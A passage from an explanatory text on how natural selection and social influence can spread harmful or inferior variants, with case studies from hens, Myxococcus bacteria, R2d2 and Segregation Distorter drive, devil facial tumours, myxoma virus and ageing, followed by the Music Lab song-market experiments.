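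The gap between 54 and 20 per cent is the best evidence that Muir's selection worked, because those two lines had the same ancestors and lived in the same kind of cage. The gap between 89 and 20 is weaker evidence that selecting groups succeeds where selecting individuals fails, although people more often cite it as proof of that. The commercial line had different ancestors, and its breeders had selected individual birds for production alone over many more generations, while Muir selected groups for survival as well as eggs. Any of these differences could have contributed to the difference in deaths. To isolate the unit of selection, an experiment would have to divide one flock at random, breed one half from its best individuals and the other from its best cages, and score both on the same traits. It would also have to repeat this with several flocks to rule out drift in a single line as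 the explanation.

Still, Durham reports that over more than 20 years of selection, egg production in one commercial line rose significantly, while deaths from aggression and cannibalism among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold. We would expect this if the selection criterion left out the harm a hen did to others. Trimming beaks also makes that harm harder for breeders to see.

Muir's method took this harm into account, because a dead hen lowers her cage's score whichever hen killed her. Housing relatives together also increased the genetic variance between cages, which made selection between them more effective. If a breeder assigns unrelated hens at random to cages of nine, only about a ninth of the genetic variance lies between cages. With half-sisters the share is about a third, so the experiment involves kinship as much as group selection.

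Muir concluded that the hens' well-being had improved, and such a fall in deaths is hard to interpret any other way, although mortality doesn't measure the aspects of cage life that don't kill the birds. The result is also clear in terms of output, since the hens that treated one another best were more profitable to keep.

### Bacteria that cheat

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that survives starvation by cooperating. Tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, and a minority of them turn into spores, which can withstand heat and drying. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation* (Khan, 2024), about one in ten cells becomes a spore, three stay rod-shaped and search for prey, and six die and provide nutrients that help the others.

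A "cheater" is a strain that makes few or no spores when alone, but in a mixed group turns a larger share of its cells into spores than the cooperators do. It lacks something that spore formation requires, and its neighbours in a mixed group make up for this. The word doesn't imply intention, and Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024) point out in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* that it also doesn't imply that the strain evolved to exploit others.

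The two cheaters in their study came from populations that had spent 1,000 generations in a nutrient-rich liquid. Velicer, Kroos and Lenski had reported in *Loss of social behaviors by Myxococcus xanthus during evolution* (1998) that populations kept for that long in an unstructured habitat tended to lose their social abilities. Cells in the liquid never starved, so they gained nothing from being able to make spores or from exploiting neighbours that could. In Sober's terms, there was selection of cheaters in the flask, but no selection for cheating until the researchers mixed them with cooperators and let them starve.

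Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, did this repeatedly. They mixed cheaters with the ordinary "wild-type" strain and took the mixtures through several cycles of starvation, in which only spores survived, and regrowth. Different cheaters met different fates:

- some became common and stayed so, with little effect on the size of the whole population;
- some persisted, but only after the whole population had crashed;
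- some died out while the wild type survived;
- some took the wild type with them, and the whole population died out.

An invented example shows how selection can lead to the last of these. Suppose that a wild-type cell's chance of becoming a spore is 10 per cent multiplied by the share of wild-type cells in the mixture, and that a cheater's chance is always twice as high. Cheaters start as 10 per cent of the cells, and about one cell in ten survives the first starvation. The ratio of cheaters to wild type doubles in every cycle, so after ten cycles cheaters make up 99 per cent of the population, and fewer than one cell in 500 would survive the next starvation. If each spore leaves 100 descendants when food returns, the population shrinks from the ninth cycle onward, even though a cheater leaves twice as many descendants on average as a wild-type cell in every cycle.

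The milder outcomes occur only if the cheaters' advantage shrinks or disappears before the cooperators die out. A cheater that does well when rare but badly when common can settle at an intermediate share of the population. If a cheater that cannot make spores alone causes the population to crash, the few surviving cells may include no cheaters, and the wild type could then recover.

Evolution can also reverse cheating. In 2006 Fiegna, Velicer and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a strain descended from an obligate cheater had regained the ability to make spores alone through a single mutation. The new strain was fitter than both the cheater and the original cooperator, and the cheater could no longer exploit it. Once cheaters are very common, a cell has hardly anyone left to exploit, so a mutation that restores independence has a large advantage. The selection that spread the defect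 therefore also created the conditions for its repair. This outcome was not guaranteed, because a population can die out before the mutation arises.

Cooperators can evolve a defence as well. In a 2011 study, Manhes and Velicer let a cooperative strain evolve for many cycles in the presence of a cheater that they did not allow to evolve. The cheater had a large advantage at the start, but by the end the cooperators outcompeted it and strongly reduced the number of spores it made. The cooperators' unevolved ancestor also did better against the cheater when the evolved strain was present. Manhes and Velicer called this suppression of the cheater selfish policing because the evolved strain gained from it directly; the benefit to third parties was a side effect.

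Whether cheaters have an advantage can depend on what the cells ate beforehand. Schaal and colleagues grew a cooperator strain and two cheater strains for four days in either nutrient-rich or nutrient-poor liquid, mixed cheaters with cooperators at a ratio of one to nine, and then starved them. The cheaters had an advantage when both strains in the mix had grown in the rich liquid, but it was generally smaller or absent when either strain had grown in the poor liquid. Earlier diet made no detectable difference to how many spores each strain produced alone, so the effect must come from how the strains interact.

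### How R2d2 gets more than its half

Most genes in a mouse come in pairs, and each egg or sperm normally has an even chance of receiving either copy. In *meiotic drive*, one copy, called a driver, gets into more than half of the offspring. Zanders and Malik (2015), in *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)*, explain that a driver can spread even if it harms the organism, because its extra share of the offspring can outweigh the harm. Drivers in males typically disable sperm that lack them, as the Segregation Distorter of fruit flies does. In females, meiosis (the cell division that produces eggs and sperm) has four products, only one of which becomes the egg, and a gene copy that gets into the egg more than half of the time has an advantage.

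R2d2 is a stretch of mouse chromosome 2 in which a segment of about 127,000 DNA letters occurs about 33 times. Didion, Morgan and colleagues (2015), in *A Multi-Megabase Copy Number Gain Causes Maternal Transmission Ratio Distortion*, crossed mice that carried R2d2 on only one of their two copies of the chromosome. Fathers passed R2d2 to 930 pups and the other version to 929, but mothers passed R2d2 to 2,423 and the other version to 1,217, or two to one. The bias varied greatly with the mothers' other genes, from none in some crosses to about 94 per cent of pups inheriting R2d2 in others.

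The bias might have come from another gene near R2d2, a possibility that a natural mutation allowed the researchers to test. They found a female whose two chromosomes matched throughout the region, except that one had lost about two-thirds of the repeats. Fifteen of her daughters inherited the full version and passed it to 78 per cent of their own young. Twelve inherited the shortened version and passed it to 53 per cent, which is not significantly different from half. The surrounding DNA was the same in both sets of sisters, so the bias came from the repeats.

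The sisters with active drive also had smaller litters, averaging 6.8 pups against 9.4 for the others. Yet they had at least as many pups that carried the element, 5.3 against 4.64. That difference could be chance (p = 0.07, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time if there were no real effect). But in two further samples, of 56 and 71 females, mothers with drive had 4.51 and 4.89 carrier pups per litter, against 3.80 and 4.13 for mothers without it, and both differences were statistically significant. R2d2 clearly harms the mother's own reproduction, even though it passes on slightly more copies of itself than a fair gene would.

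To work out how much harm such an element can do and still spread, suppose that it is rare, that it drives only in females, and that only carrier mothers lose offspring because of it. Let *k* be the fraction of a carrier mother's surviving offspring that inherit the element, and let *s* be the fraction of her offspring that she loses because of it. Suppose also that an ordinary couple leaves two surviving offspring, which keeps the population size constant. Since carriers are rare, they almost always mate with non-carriers.

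1. A carrier father leaves two offspring, and on average one of them inherits the element.
2. A carrier mother leaves 2(1 − s) offspring, and 2k(1 − s) of them inherit it.
3. Half of all carriers are male and half are female, so the average carrier leaves [1 + 2k(1 − s)]/2 carriers.
4. This is more than one, and the element spreads, if **k(1 − s) > 1/2**.

R2d2 spreads if a carrier mother produces more carriers than half of a normal litter. Among the sisters, *k* is 0.78 and 1 − s is 6.8/9.4, or 0.72. The product is 0.56, which is above one half, so R2d2 would spread, with about 6 per cent more carriers in each generation. With the same bias, it would break even if litters fell to 6.0 pups. The two larger samples give products of 0.58 and 0.60. These estimates are based on pups counted at birth, and would be too high if carrier daughters also survived or reproduced less well later in life.

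R2d2 persists because carrier fathers transmit it without the loss of young that carrier mothers suffer. If fathers lost the same fraction, the average carrier would leave (1 − s)(1 + 2k)/2 carriers, or about 0.93 with the sisters' figures, and the element would die out.

*An egg sabotaging mechanism drives non-Mendelian transmission in mice* (2024) revises the explanation of the bias. It reports that the chromosome with R2d2 at first faces either way at random. If it is on its way out of the egg, it lags behind and tends to stay. The egg then has both copies of chromosome 2, and the embryo dies. Most surviving embryos therefore come from eggs that were going to receive R2d2 anyway. Didion and colleagues had thought that R2d2 was more likely to end up in the egg, and that the deaths of some embryos added to the effect.

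If this happened every time and nothing else changed, half the eggs would die and every survivor would carry the element. Then *k* would be 1 and *s* would be 1/2, so *k*(1 − *s*) would be 1/2, and R2d2 would gain nothing from the deaths. It gains only if the loss of some embryos is partly offset, perhaps because their litter-mates then have more room or nourishment. The surplus of carrier pups suggests that something like this happens in mice, though we can't tell what it is from the litter counts alone.

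### The sweep in the breeding colony

R2d2 became a practical problem for the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, which breeds the Diversity Outbred mice. Researchers use these mice, which descend from eight founder strains, to trace traits to particular genes. This works best if all eight strains remain well represented, with each founder's version of a gene at about 12.5 per cent. *Diversity Outbred Mice at 21* (Chesler, Gatti and colleagues, 2016) reports that the version with R2d2 had passed 60 per cent by the twelfth generation.

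The colony's breeding rules had probably made the spread easier. The breeders picked one son and one daughter at random from each of 175 lineages to be parents, so a mother with seven pups supplied as many breeders as a mother with ten, as long as she had at least one of each sex. This rule protects genetic variety because no family can take over by being large. It also makes *s* nearly zero, so any *k* above one half is enough for the variant to spread. In a related set of lines that was being inbred from the same eight founders, the R2d2 version had levelled off at about 20 per cent. Drive only works in mothers with two different copies, and inbred mothers usually have two identical ones.

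If R2d2 had reached 100 per cent, neighbouring DNA from the other seven founders would have disappeared through the hitchhiking described earlier, leaving a "blind spot" on a chromosome to which geneticists had already traced more than 145 variable traits. The breeders decided to remove R2d2, and from the thirteenth generation they tested the mating pairs for three DNA markers on chromosome 2 and favoured offspring with the fewest copies. They had expected its frequency to fall below 15 per cent in one generation, but transmission through some mothers was far more biased than they had assumed. They did not reach the point of finding no copies among the breeding pairs until generation 21. They saved the founder strain's DNA on either side of R2d2, with little disturbance to most other chromosomes.

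They had also hoped to reintroduce the lost region from a mouse whose R2d2 had fewer repeats. But when they tested the mouse's descendants, 159 pups had inherited the element and 108 had not, a biased transmission rate of about 60 per cent, so they dropped the plan. The mouse's mutation differed from the one in the two sets of sisters, and having fewer repeats was evidently not always enough to stop the drive.

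### Cause in the laboratory and frequency in nature

In each of these experiments, researchers made a single change, or found one that had occurred naturally, and observed the effects. The shortened R2d2 is the cleanest example because it separates the element's own effect from the effects of everything near it. Muir's change of criterion and the mixing of bacterial strains come close, subject to the reservations about controls. Such work can establish that selection spreads a harmful variant, or that a different way of selecting removes it, under the conditions tested.

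It is unclear how often those conditions occur elsewhere. Wild birds do not live in cages with their half-sisters, and no geneticist selects which families will breed. Michigan State University, announcing the first report of cheating in *Myxococcus*, suggested that cheaters "may be common in natural populations". In soil, however, the cells within one fruiting body differ much less than cells from different fruiting bodies, which leaves a cheater fewer cooperators to exploit. *Myxococcus* can also distinguish kin from strangers. Khan describes a surface protein, TraA, that lets cells share membrane material only with cells that have a matching version, and strains that share by mistake can poison one another. Food is also probably scarcer in soil than in rich laboratory broth, and Schaal and colleagues found that scarcity tends to remove the cheater's advantage.

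Laboratory work may underestimate how common meiotic drive is. Zanders and Malik note that drive can be seen only in animals with two different versions of a gene, while geneticists mostly work with inbred animals. Other genes can hide a driver by suppressing it, and what looks like drive may be caused by the weakness of embryos with the other version. In females a driver may cause only a slight skew in inheritance and no obvious infertility. The known cases are striking. *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* lists a transmission of 83 per cent for the chromosomal "knobs" of maize and up to 95 per cent for R2d2. A driver with a transmission of 52 per cent could escape notice in most studies and still spread if it did no harm.

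R2d2 also occurs outside laboratories. In *R2d2 Drives Selfish Sweeps in the House Mouse*, Didion, Morgan and colleagues (2016) found evidence that it was spreading in some populations, and concluded that drive can favour mutations with neutral or even negative effects on the animals' overall fitness. They left the question of how common such sweeps are to further study.

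## Harmful traits that persist in wild populations

The harms that persist in wild populations differ in whom they affect. A gene such as R2d2 can spread at its carrier's expense, and so can a parasite. Some traits help an animal when it is young but harm it when it is old, while others help it throughout its life but harm other individuals.

| | What gains | What loses | Standard that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
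| Segregation Distorter in fruit flies | one form of chromosome 2 | the males that carry it | the carrier's fertility |
| Facial cancer in Tasmanian devils | a line of tumour cells | the devils it infects | the carrier's welfare and the size of the population |
| Myxoma virus in rabbits | a strain of virus | the rabbits it infects | the carrier's welfare |
| Ageing | genes that help early in life | the same animal later on | welfare over a whole life |
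| Parasitic wasps | the wasp and its genes | the caterpillar | the welfare of everyone affected |

### A chromosome that disables rival sperm

Segregation Distorter is a form of chromosome 2 in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. A male with one copy passes it to nearly all of his young instead of the usual half. The chromosome carries a shortened extra copy of a gene called *RanGAP*, and the protein from this copy collects in the wrong part of the cell. Sperm with a long stretch of repeated DNA called *Responder* then fail to pack their DNA properly and do not work. Ordinary chromosomes usually have 700 or more of these repeats, but Segregation Distorter has so few that the sperm carrying it are unharmed.

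By the reasoning used for R2d2, such an element should spread when rare unless male carriers lose half their offspring. Yet in most populations it makes up only 1 to 5 per cent of second chromosomes. Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues (2009), in *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations*, list several factors that limit its spread. Some rival chromosomes have short *Responders*, and genes elsewhere suppress the drive. Males with one copy are less fertile because they lose half their sperm. Some males with two copies are sterile, and many copies have picked up mutations that kill any fly inheriting the same version from both parents.

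Effects that need two copies can't do much to limit an element this rare. If it makes up 2 per cent of chromosomes and flies mate at random, only one copy in fifty is in a fly with a second copy. Even if every fly with two copies died, an element with perfect drive in males and fair transmission in females would spread until every surviving fly had one copy, provided nothing else held it back. So the main limits on its spread probably act in flies with a single copy. If half of the rival chromosomes were insensitive, for example, average transmission by males would fall to 75 per cent, and the element would stop spreading if male carriers lost a third of their offspring. Presgraves and colleagues are unsure whether the known limits are enough to explain the low frequency.

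The t-haplotype, a driving form of mouse chromosome 17, harms males that carry even one copy. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* (Friocourt, Perrin and colleagues, 2023) reports that these males pass it to as many as 99 per cent of their young, yet its frequency stays at 10 to 25 per cent. Males with two copies are sterile. Those with one copy do badly when their sperm compete with an ordinary male's, because the drive also damages some of the sperm that carry it.

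The overall frequency of driving chromosomes can stay steady while the versions in circulation change rapidly. Presgraves and colleagues screened 452 lines of flies from sub-Saharan Africa and found 12 Segregation Distorter chromosomes, a frequency of 1.3 to 2.7 per cent. Ten were SD-Mal, a type in which two overlapping stretches of the chromosome are reversed. In the laboratory, males with SD-Mal fathered 10,664 young, none of which inherited the rival chromosome. The other two Segregation Distorter chromosomes showed no detectable drive. All ten copies of SD-Mal were identical at more than 8,100 DNA letters sampled from a region covering 39 per cent of the chromosome, as expected if they had all spread recently from one ancestor.

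Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene*, estimate that SD-Mal began to spread some 1,260 to 1,640 years ago. It swept only among drivers, largely replacing other Segregation Distorter chromosomes, and only 3 of 204 genomes from Zambia carried it.

The winning type also accumulated harmful mutations. Its rearrangements hold together the parts that drive requires, but they also prevent it from exchanging most of its DNA with ordinary chromosomes, and that exchange would help remove the mutations. Each of the ten copies in the first study killed flies that inherited it from both parents, and each did so through a different mutation. Among ordinary second chromosomes, 29 per cent were lethal or nearly so. In the Zambian sample, the ratio of mutations that alter a protein to those that do not was 2.3 times as high as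 on ordinary chromosomes.

### Cancers that move between devils

The cells that divide fastest take over a tumour, but the cancer cells usually all die with the animal. A few lines of cancer cells in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some bivalves have outlived their original hosts by infecting new ones, as *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers* (2025) describes.

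The first contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils, DFT1, began in a nerve-sheath cell of one female, probably between 1982 and 1991. Devils bite each other in disputes over carcasses, territory and mates, and the bites pass on living tumour cells, so every DFT1 tumour today descends from that female's cells. A devil's immune system would normally reject another animal's tissue, but DFT1 cells display few of the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise foreign tissue. The disease kills nearly every devil that catches it.

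*Study quantifies devils’ decline due to facial tumour disease*, from the University of Tasmania, reports that the Tasmanian devil population fell from a peak of 53,000 in 1996 to about 17,000 by the time of the study, published in 2021. The researchers based these estimates on spotlight counts and nearly 2,000 nights of trapping. They found that local populations had fallen by about 82 per cent, and forecast that the total would level off at around 12,000 within a decade. *SAVING OUR DARLING DEVILS* (Mathis, 2026) puts the population at around 15,000 in recent years. No monitored population had died out at the time of the 2021 study, though *Boost or Bust* (2025) still describes the species as declining across its range.

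Biologists once feared that devils would go extinct because of how the disease spreads. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006) explains that if transmission depends on how densely animals live, a disease dies out once its hosts are too sparse to spread it. If transmission depends on the proportion of animals infected, as with diseases that spread through mating, there is no such threshold. Devils bite one another particularly during mating, so the tumour could in principle have kept spreading until only one pair was left. Later evidence suggests that density also affects transmission.

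Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *The devil in more detail*, judge that Tasmanian devils are unlikely to go extinct. Infected females often live long enough to breed in the next season. Sick devils have less contact with others, and females' home ranges have shrunk and overlap less. Genes that affect resistance are changing in frequency, and some tumours now shrink without treatment. But in the review's two computer models, devils died out over 50 generations, about a century, in 21 per cent of runs of the first and 23 per cent of runs of the second, which allowed both animals and tumours to evolve.

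Researchers disagree about whether transmission has slowed. One group used 51 tumour genomes to estimate that the number of new infections per infected devil had risen to about 3.5 in two tumour lineages and then fallen to about 1. Critics pointed out that the study had overestimated the tumour's mutation rate. Storfer and colleagues accept this but maintain that the decline remains after correction. Several of them worked on the original study, so a check by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

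A second cancer, DFT2, arose in a male devil, and biologists detected it in 2014. In the laboratory, its cells grow twice as fast as DFT1 cells and outgrow them when the two are mixed, even when DFT2 starts outnumbered 30 to 70. This advantage has not yet made DFT2 kill faster in the wild, where selection also depends on reaching another devil. In July 2026, the University of Tasmania reported that DFT2 was spreading more slowly than expected and that affected populations had remained stable.

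### Myxoma virus and the cost of killing too fast

Myxoma virus causes only a mild skin tumour in some South American rabbits. The strain that scientists released in Australia in 1950 to control European rabbits killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. In *A comparison of the virulence for European rabbits* (1957), the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleague Ian Marshall measured how the virus's deadliness changed after its release. They infected laboratory rabbits with virus samples from the field. These rabbits had no inherited resistance, so a fall in deaths meant that the virus had changed.

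Within a few years, most samples belonged to a middle grade that killed 70 to 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits. The original grade became rare, but strains that killed fewer than half of the rabbits remained a small minority.

Australian mosquitoes carry the virus on their mouthparts after probing the sores of an infected rabbit. The most lethal strains killed the rabbit so soon that mosquitoes had only a few days to pick up the virus. The mildest produced sores that contained less virus and healed sooner. Roy Anderson and Robert May (1982), in *Coevolution of hosts and parasites*, expressed the trade-off in a formula. When hosts are plentiful, each infection leads on average to

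β/(μ + α + ν)

new ones, where β is the number of new infections per day, μ is the daily death rate from other causes, α is the death rate from the disease and ν is the recovery rate. If a virus could reduce α without changing anything else, harmlessness would always win. In rabbits, a lower α came with a higher ν.

In an invented example, let the transmission rate β be 0.5 and the death rate from other causes μ be 0.01. A severe strain that kills hosts at a rate α of 0.1, with no recoveries, causes about 4.5 new infections per infected host. A mild strain with α = 0.005 and a recovery rate ν of 0.085 causes 5, and an intermediate one with α = 0.04 and ν = 0.01 causes 8.3. Selection can therefore favour the intermediate strain even though it kills two-thirds of its hosts. It is a mistake to cite myxoma as proof that diseases become harmless in time.

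The rabbits also evolved resistance. Fenner and Francis Ratcliffe record in *Myxomatosis* (1965) that a strain which had killed 90 per cent of wild rabbits from Lake Urana, in New South Wales, killed only about a quarter of those tested after the population had been through seven epidemics. Resistant rabbits clear moderate strains quickly, which gives more aggressive strains an advantage. Peter Kerr and colleagues (2017), in *Next step in the ongoing arms race between myxoma virus and wild rabbits in Australia is a novel disease phenotype*, infected laboratory rabbits with viruses collected in the 1990s. Many died from an immune collapse resembling septic shock, often without the usual swellings. The virus had become more dangerous to rabbits without resistance, probably because it had adapted to resistant ones.

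The farmers who wanted fewer rabbits had the opposite standard of value. For them the early fall in deaths was the failure.

### Genes that help early and harm late

The genes behind ageing usually pass from parent to offspring, so they spread only if their carriers reproduce. George Williams argued in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence* (1957) that such genes can still harm an animal later in life. He imagined a gene that helps young bones to harden and later hardens the arteries. Many animals die of accidents, predators or hunger before their arteries matter, so the early benefit affects selection more than the later harm.

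If half of all adults die each year whatever their genes, and each survivor has the same number of young every season, then an average adult produces half of its young in its first season and only 1 in 512 from the tenth season onward. In such a population, a gene that killed every carrier just before the tenth season would reduce the average number of young by about 0.2 per cent. If the gene also increased the number produced in the first season by 1 per cent, it would raise the lifetime total by 0.5 per cent, which would outweigh the loss, and the gene would spread.

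Roundworms (*Caenorhabditis elegans*) with a weakened version of the gene *daf-2* live much longer than ordinary worms. *Fitness cost of extended lifespan in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Nicole Jenkins, Gawain McColl and Gordon Lithgow, 2004) reports that when the two kinds were kept together, the long-lived worms disappeared within four generations because they had fewer young in early adulthood. The ordinary version of the gene therefore displaces the weakened one, even though it shortens life, because it helps worms reproduce early.

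The long-lived worms were laboratory mutants, so the experiment does not show that wild worms vary in this way. Ageing also does not always require a trade-off. Peter Medawar pointed out in 1952 that mutations whose only effect is harm late in life can accumulate, because selection against them is weak. Under both explanations, an animal can have high fitness and still suffer in old age.

### Darwin's wasps

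On 22 May 1860 Darwin wrote to the American botanist Asa Gray about what his theory implied for religion. The world seemed to him to contain too much misery. He could not believe that a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created ichneumon wasps to feed "within the living bodies of caterpillars", or made cats play with mice. Still, he was reluctant to attribute everything to brute force, and was inclined to think that the laws of nature were designed and the details left to chance.

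A female ichneumon lays her eggs in or on a caterpillar, and her larvae eat it. In some species they leave the vital organs until last, which keeps the food fresh. This benefits the larvae and all their genes. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin claimed that natural selection never produces anything in a living thing that harms it. Segregation Distorter is an exception, but the wasp fits the claim because the harm falls on the caterpillar.

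How badly it fails depends on whether caterpillars can suffer, which scientists have not settled. Darwin's second example is much less doubtful because few people would deny that a mouse can feel pain and fear. The mouse's pain affects selection on the cat only if it changes how many kittens the cat leaves.

### The parliament of genes

Most genes do not bias their own transmission as Segregation Distorter does. Friocourt and colleagues treat such bias as a set of exceptions to the rule of equal transmission. Most animals also have eyes, guts and immune systems that work well, which would be hard to explain if their genes were mostly harmful to them.

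Egbert Leigh offered an explanation in *Adaptation and Diversity* (1971). He compared the genome to a parliament of genes, in which each gene acts to increase its own copies but the others combine to suppress any that harms them. Consider a gene on chromosome 3 of a male fly that carries Segregation Distorter on chromosome 2. The drive reduces the number of offspring the male has, and so the number of copies the chromosome 3 gene leaves. Nothing offsets this loss, because the gene is still in only half of the surviving sperm, as it would be without the drive. A mutation on chromosome 3 that blocks the drive therefore leaves more copies than the version it replaces.

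The same is true of almost every gene except those close to the driver, which share its extra transmission, so a mutation that blocks the drive could arise at many places in the genome. But selection for such a mutation is weak while the driver is rare. If 4 per cent of males carry a driver that reduces each carrier's offspring by a fifth, a mutation that blocks it completely raises the average male's number of offspring by only 0.8 per cent.

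In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Thomas Scott and Stuart West (2019) used mathematical models and simulations to study how selfish genetic elements are suppressed. Suppressors spread faster against elements that did more harm. Selection among the selfish elements also tended to favour those with larger effects, which made suppression more likely. They concluded that genetic conflict will often have little effect on how organisms behave. Their results depend on whether suitable suppressors can arise.

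Suppression has occurred in the wild in *Hypolimnas bolina*, a butterfly on the Samoan islands. It carries *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that mothers pass to their eggs but males can't transmit. This strain kills male embryos, which may leave more food for their infected sisters. Sylvain Charlat and colleagues (2007), in *Extraordinary Flux in Sex Ratio*, report that males made up about 1 per cent of the population in 2001 and about 40 per cent by 2006. The bacterium persisted, but the butterflies had acquired a gene that stopped it from killing males. When nearly every mother carries the bacterium and males are very scarce, a gene that protects sons from it has an enormous advantage.

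Suppression does not always end the conflict. Friocourt and colleagues describe related genes on the X and Y chromosomes of mice, *Slx* and *Sly*, that bias transmission in opposite directions. House mice in different populations have roughly 50 to 150 copies of them, and populations with more copies of one tend to have more of the other. The effects largely cancel, but the mice are left with many extra genes.

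What helps a gene spread also helps its carrier reproduce if the gene can reach the next generation only through the carrier's offspring, and if it has the same chance as its rivals of getting into each of them. Developing sperm help to keep those chances equal by sharing gene products through bridges between the cells, which makes it harder for a gene to poison only the sperm that lack it. Segregation Distorter still makes the chances unequal. Myxoma virus and the devil tumours don't need the carrier's offspring at all, since they can leave a host without passing through its young.

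Even when no gene in an organism spreads at the expense of the others, selection favors only what helps the organism reproduce. Every gene in an ichneumon wasp larva is more likely to be passed on if the larva eats well, regardless of the harm to the caterpillar it feeds on. Nor does selection favor a comfortable old age that adds nothing to the number or survival of the organism's descendants.

### What field studies miss

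Presgraves and colleagues warn that the known drivers may not be typical. Breeding experiments miss weak and suppressed drivers, as well as any driver that has become universal, because no rival version remains for it to beat. Selfish genes therefore seem rarer than they have been. The two African Segregation Distorter chromosomes without detectable drive would have passed as normal in a breeding test, and only a DNA test identified them.

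Field researchers also have to infer causes from the evidence that remains. The estimated date of SD-Mal's spread assumes a particular population size and ten generations of flies a year. Traffic as well as cancer could reduce Tasmanian devil numbers, and researchers can't observe how the same population would have fared without the tumour.

The greatest gap in the evidence concerns populations that died out. In 2006, *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* reported no known case in which a disease confined to one host species had driven that species extinct. Such extinctions may be rare because diseases often decline along with their hosts, but a small population could also die out before anyone found the cause.

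A driver can destroy a laboratory population. Terrence Lyttle attached Segregation Distorter to the Y chromosome in flies, so that males with the combination fathered almost only sons. In *Experimental population genetics of meiotic drive systems* (1977), he reported that it could eliminate whole cage populations because they ran out of females. Wild populations that died out this way would be missing from later surveys, so we cannot use the frequency of mild outcomes among surviving populations to judge how often the harm was fatal.

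## Experiments and platform data on what people pass on

Nobody can rerun the history of a wild population to see how much of the outcome was luck, but sociologists have done something close to this with songs. Songs, stories and posts are also useful for research because people can say which ones they like, believe or want to see, and researchers can use those answers as a standard of value.

An item may spread because people like it, it is true, it had a lucky start, or a chart or ranking algorithm shows it to more people. The studies below differ in which of these causes they can tell apart.

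### The same songs in eight separate worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website called Music Lab, where visitors could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Between October 2004 and March 2005 it had 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website popular with teenagers. The site randomly assigned a fifth of them to see only the names of the bands and songs, and each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

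Visitors who saw no download counts could not copy one another's choices, so a song's share of their downloads served as an independent measure of its quality. Differences between worlds showed the effect of chance, because each world had the same songs, the same starting counts and the same kind of visitor.

Chance mattered a great deal. In *Bit by Bit*, his later book on research methods, Salganik reports that the song "Lockdown" by 52metro came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The middling songs were the least predictable in rank, but the best songs were the least predictable in market share, because coming first instead of fifth makes a large difference to a song's share of downloads.

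The researchers also varied how prominent the download counts were. In one experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the other they were in a list with the most downloaded at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that a visitor to the grid had about a 20 per cent chance of playing the most popular song and a 7 per cent chance of playing an average one. With the list, the chances were almost 50 per cent and about 5 per cent.

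Success also became more unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means all songs get equally many downloads and 1 means a single song gets every download, the worlds with the grid scored between 0.28 and 0.42 and those with the ranked list between 0.45 and 0.56. The score was only 0.19 among visitors who saw the songs as a list without counts. Differences between worlds were about 50 per cent larger with the ranked list than with the grid, although this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

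The counts seem to have worked mainly by influencing which songs people played. In the experiment with the list, 40 per cent of plays in the eight worlds ended in a download, compared with 38 per cent among visitors who saw no counts.

A song that gets a few early downloads, perhaps by pure luck, attracts more listeners and so more downloads. This kind of frequency dependence magnifies drift. Averaging a song's success over all eight worlds cancels out most of the luck, and the average is closely related to the song's appeal. Selection did favour the better songs, but a record company sees only one world, so it can't average out the luck.

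Salganik and Watts prefer the word "appeal" to "quality", with good reason. Visitors chose what to play from the names alone, and the median visitor played just one song, according to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, so a catchy title could raise a song's measured quality. Still, listeners more often downloaded the songs that got more stars (a correlation of 0.87), which suggests that the music itself mattered too.

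Appeal also depends on the audience. A third experiment had 2,930 older and more international participants, whose independent choices correlated only weakly (0.37) with those of the younger group. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight younger worlds that used the list, but came fifth and sixth in the two older ones. The older visitors played about twice as many songs each, and their worlds seemed to differ less from one another. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to escape notice when people tried more songs.

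### Whether the better option recovers

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether a lucky start fades or lasts by showing 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking, in which the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Many songs kept some of their false success, though the very best recovered much of their popularity in the long run. The false counts weakened the link between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. This was a loss for the participants, since they found less that they wanted to keep.

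Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that such errors usually correct themselves. An inferior option can stay on top only if people keep choosing it at least as often as those before them did. In his example, only 15 per cent of people would choose option A if left alone, but 95 per cent of the first group happen to pick it. If later choosers are swayed halfway towards the share they see, the next group chooses A 55 per cent of the time. If the groups are equally large, A's overall share then falls to 75 per cent, the following group chooses it 45 per cent of the time, and its share keeps falling.

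In six earlier experiments that van de Rijt reanalysed, the better option was always gaining popularity. They included Solomon Asch's studies of conformity in the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. The subjects' answers agreed with the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time when everyone else gave it, but only 9 per cent of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option came to dominate in every trial.

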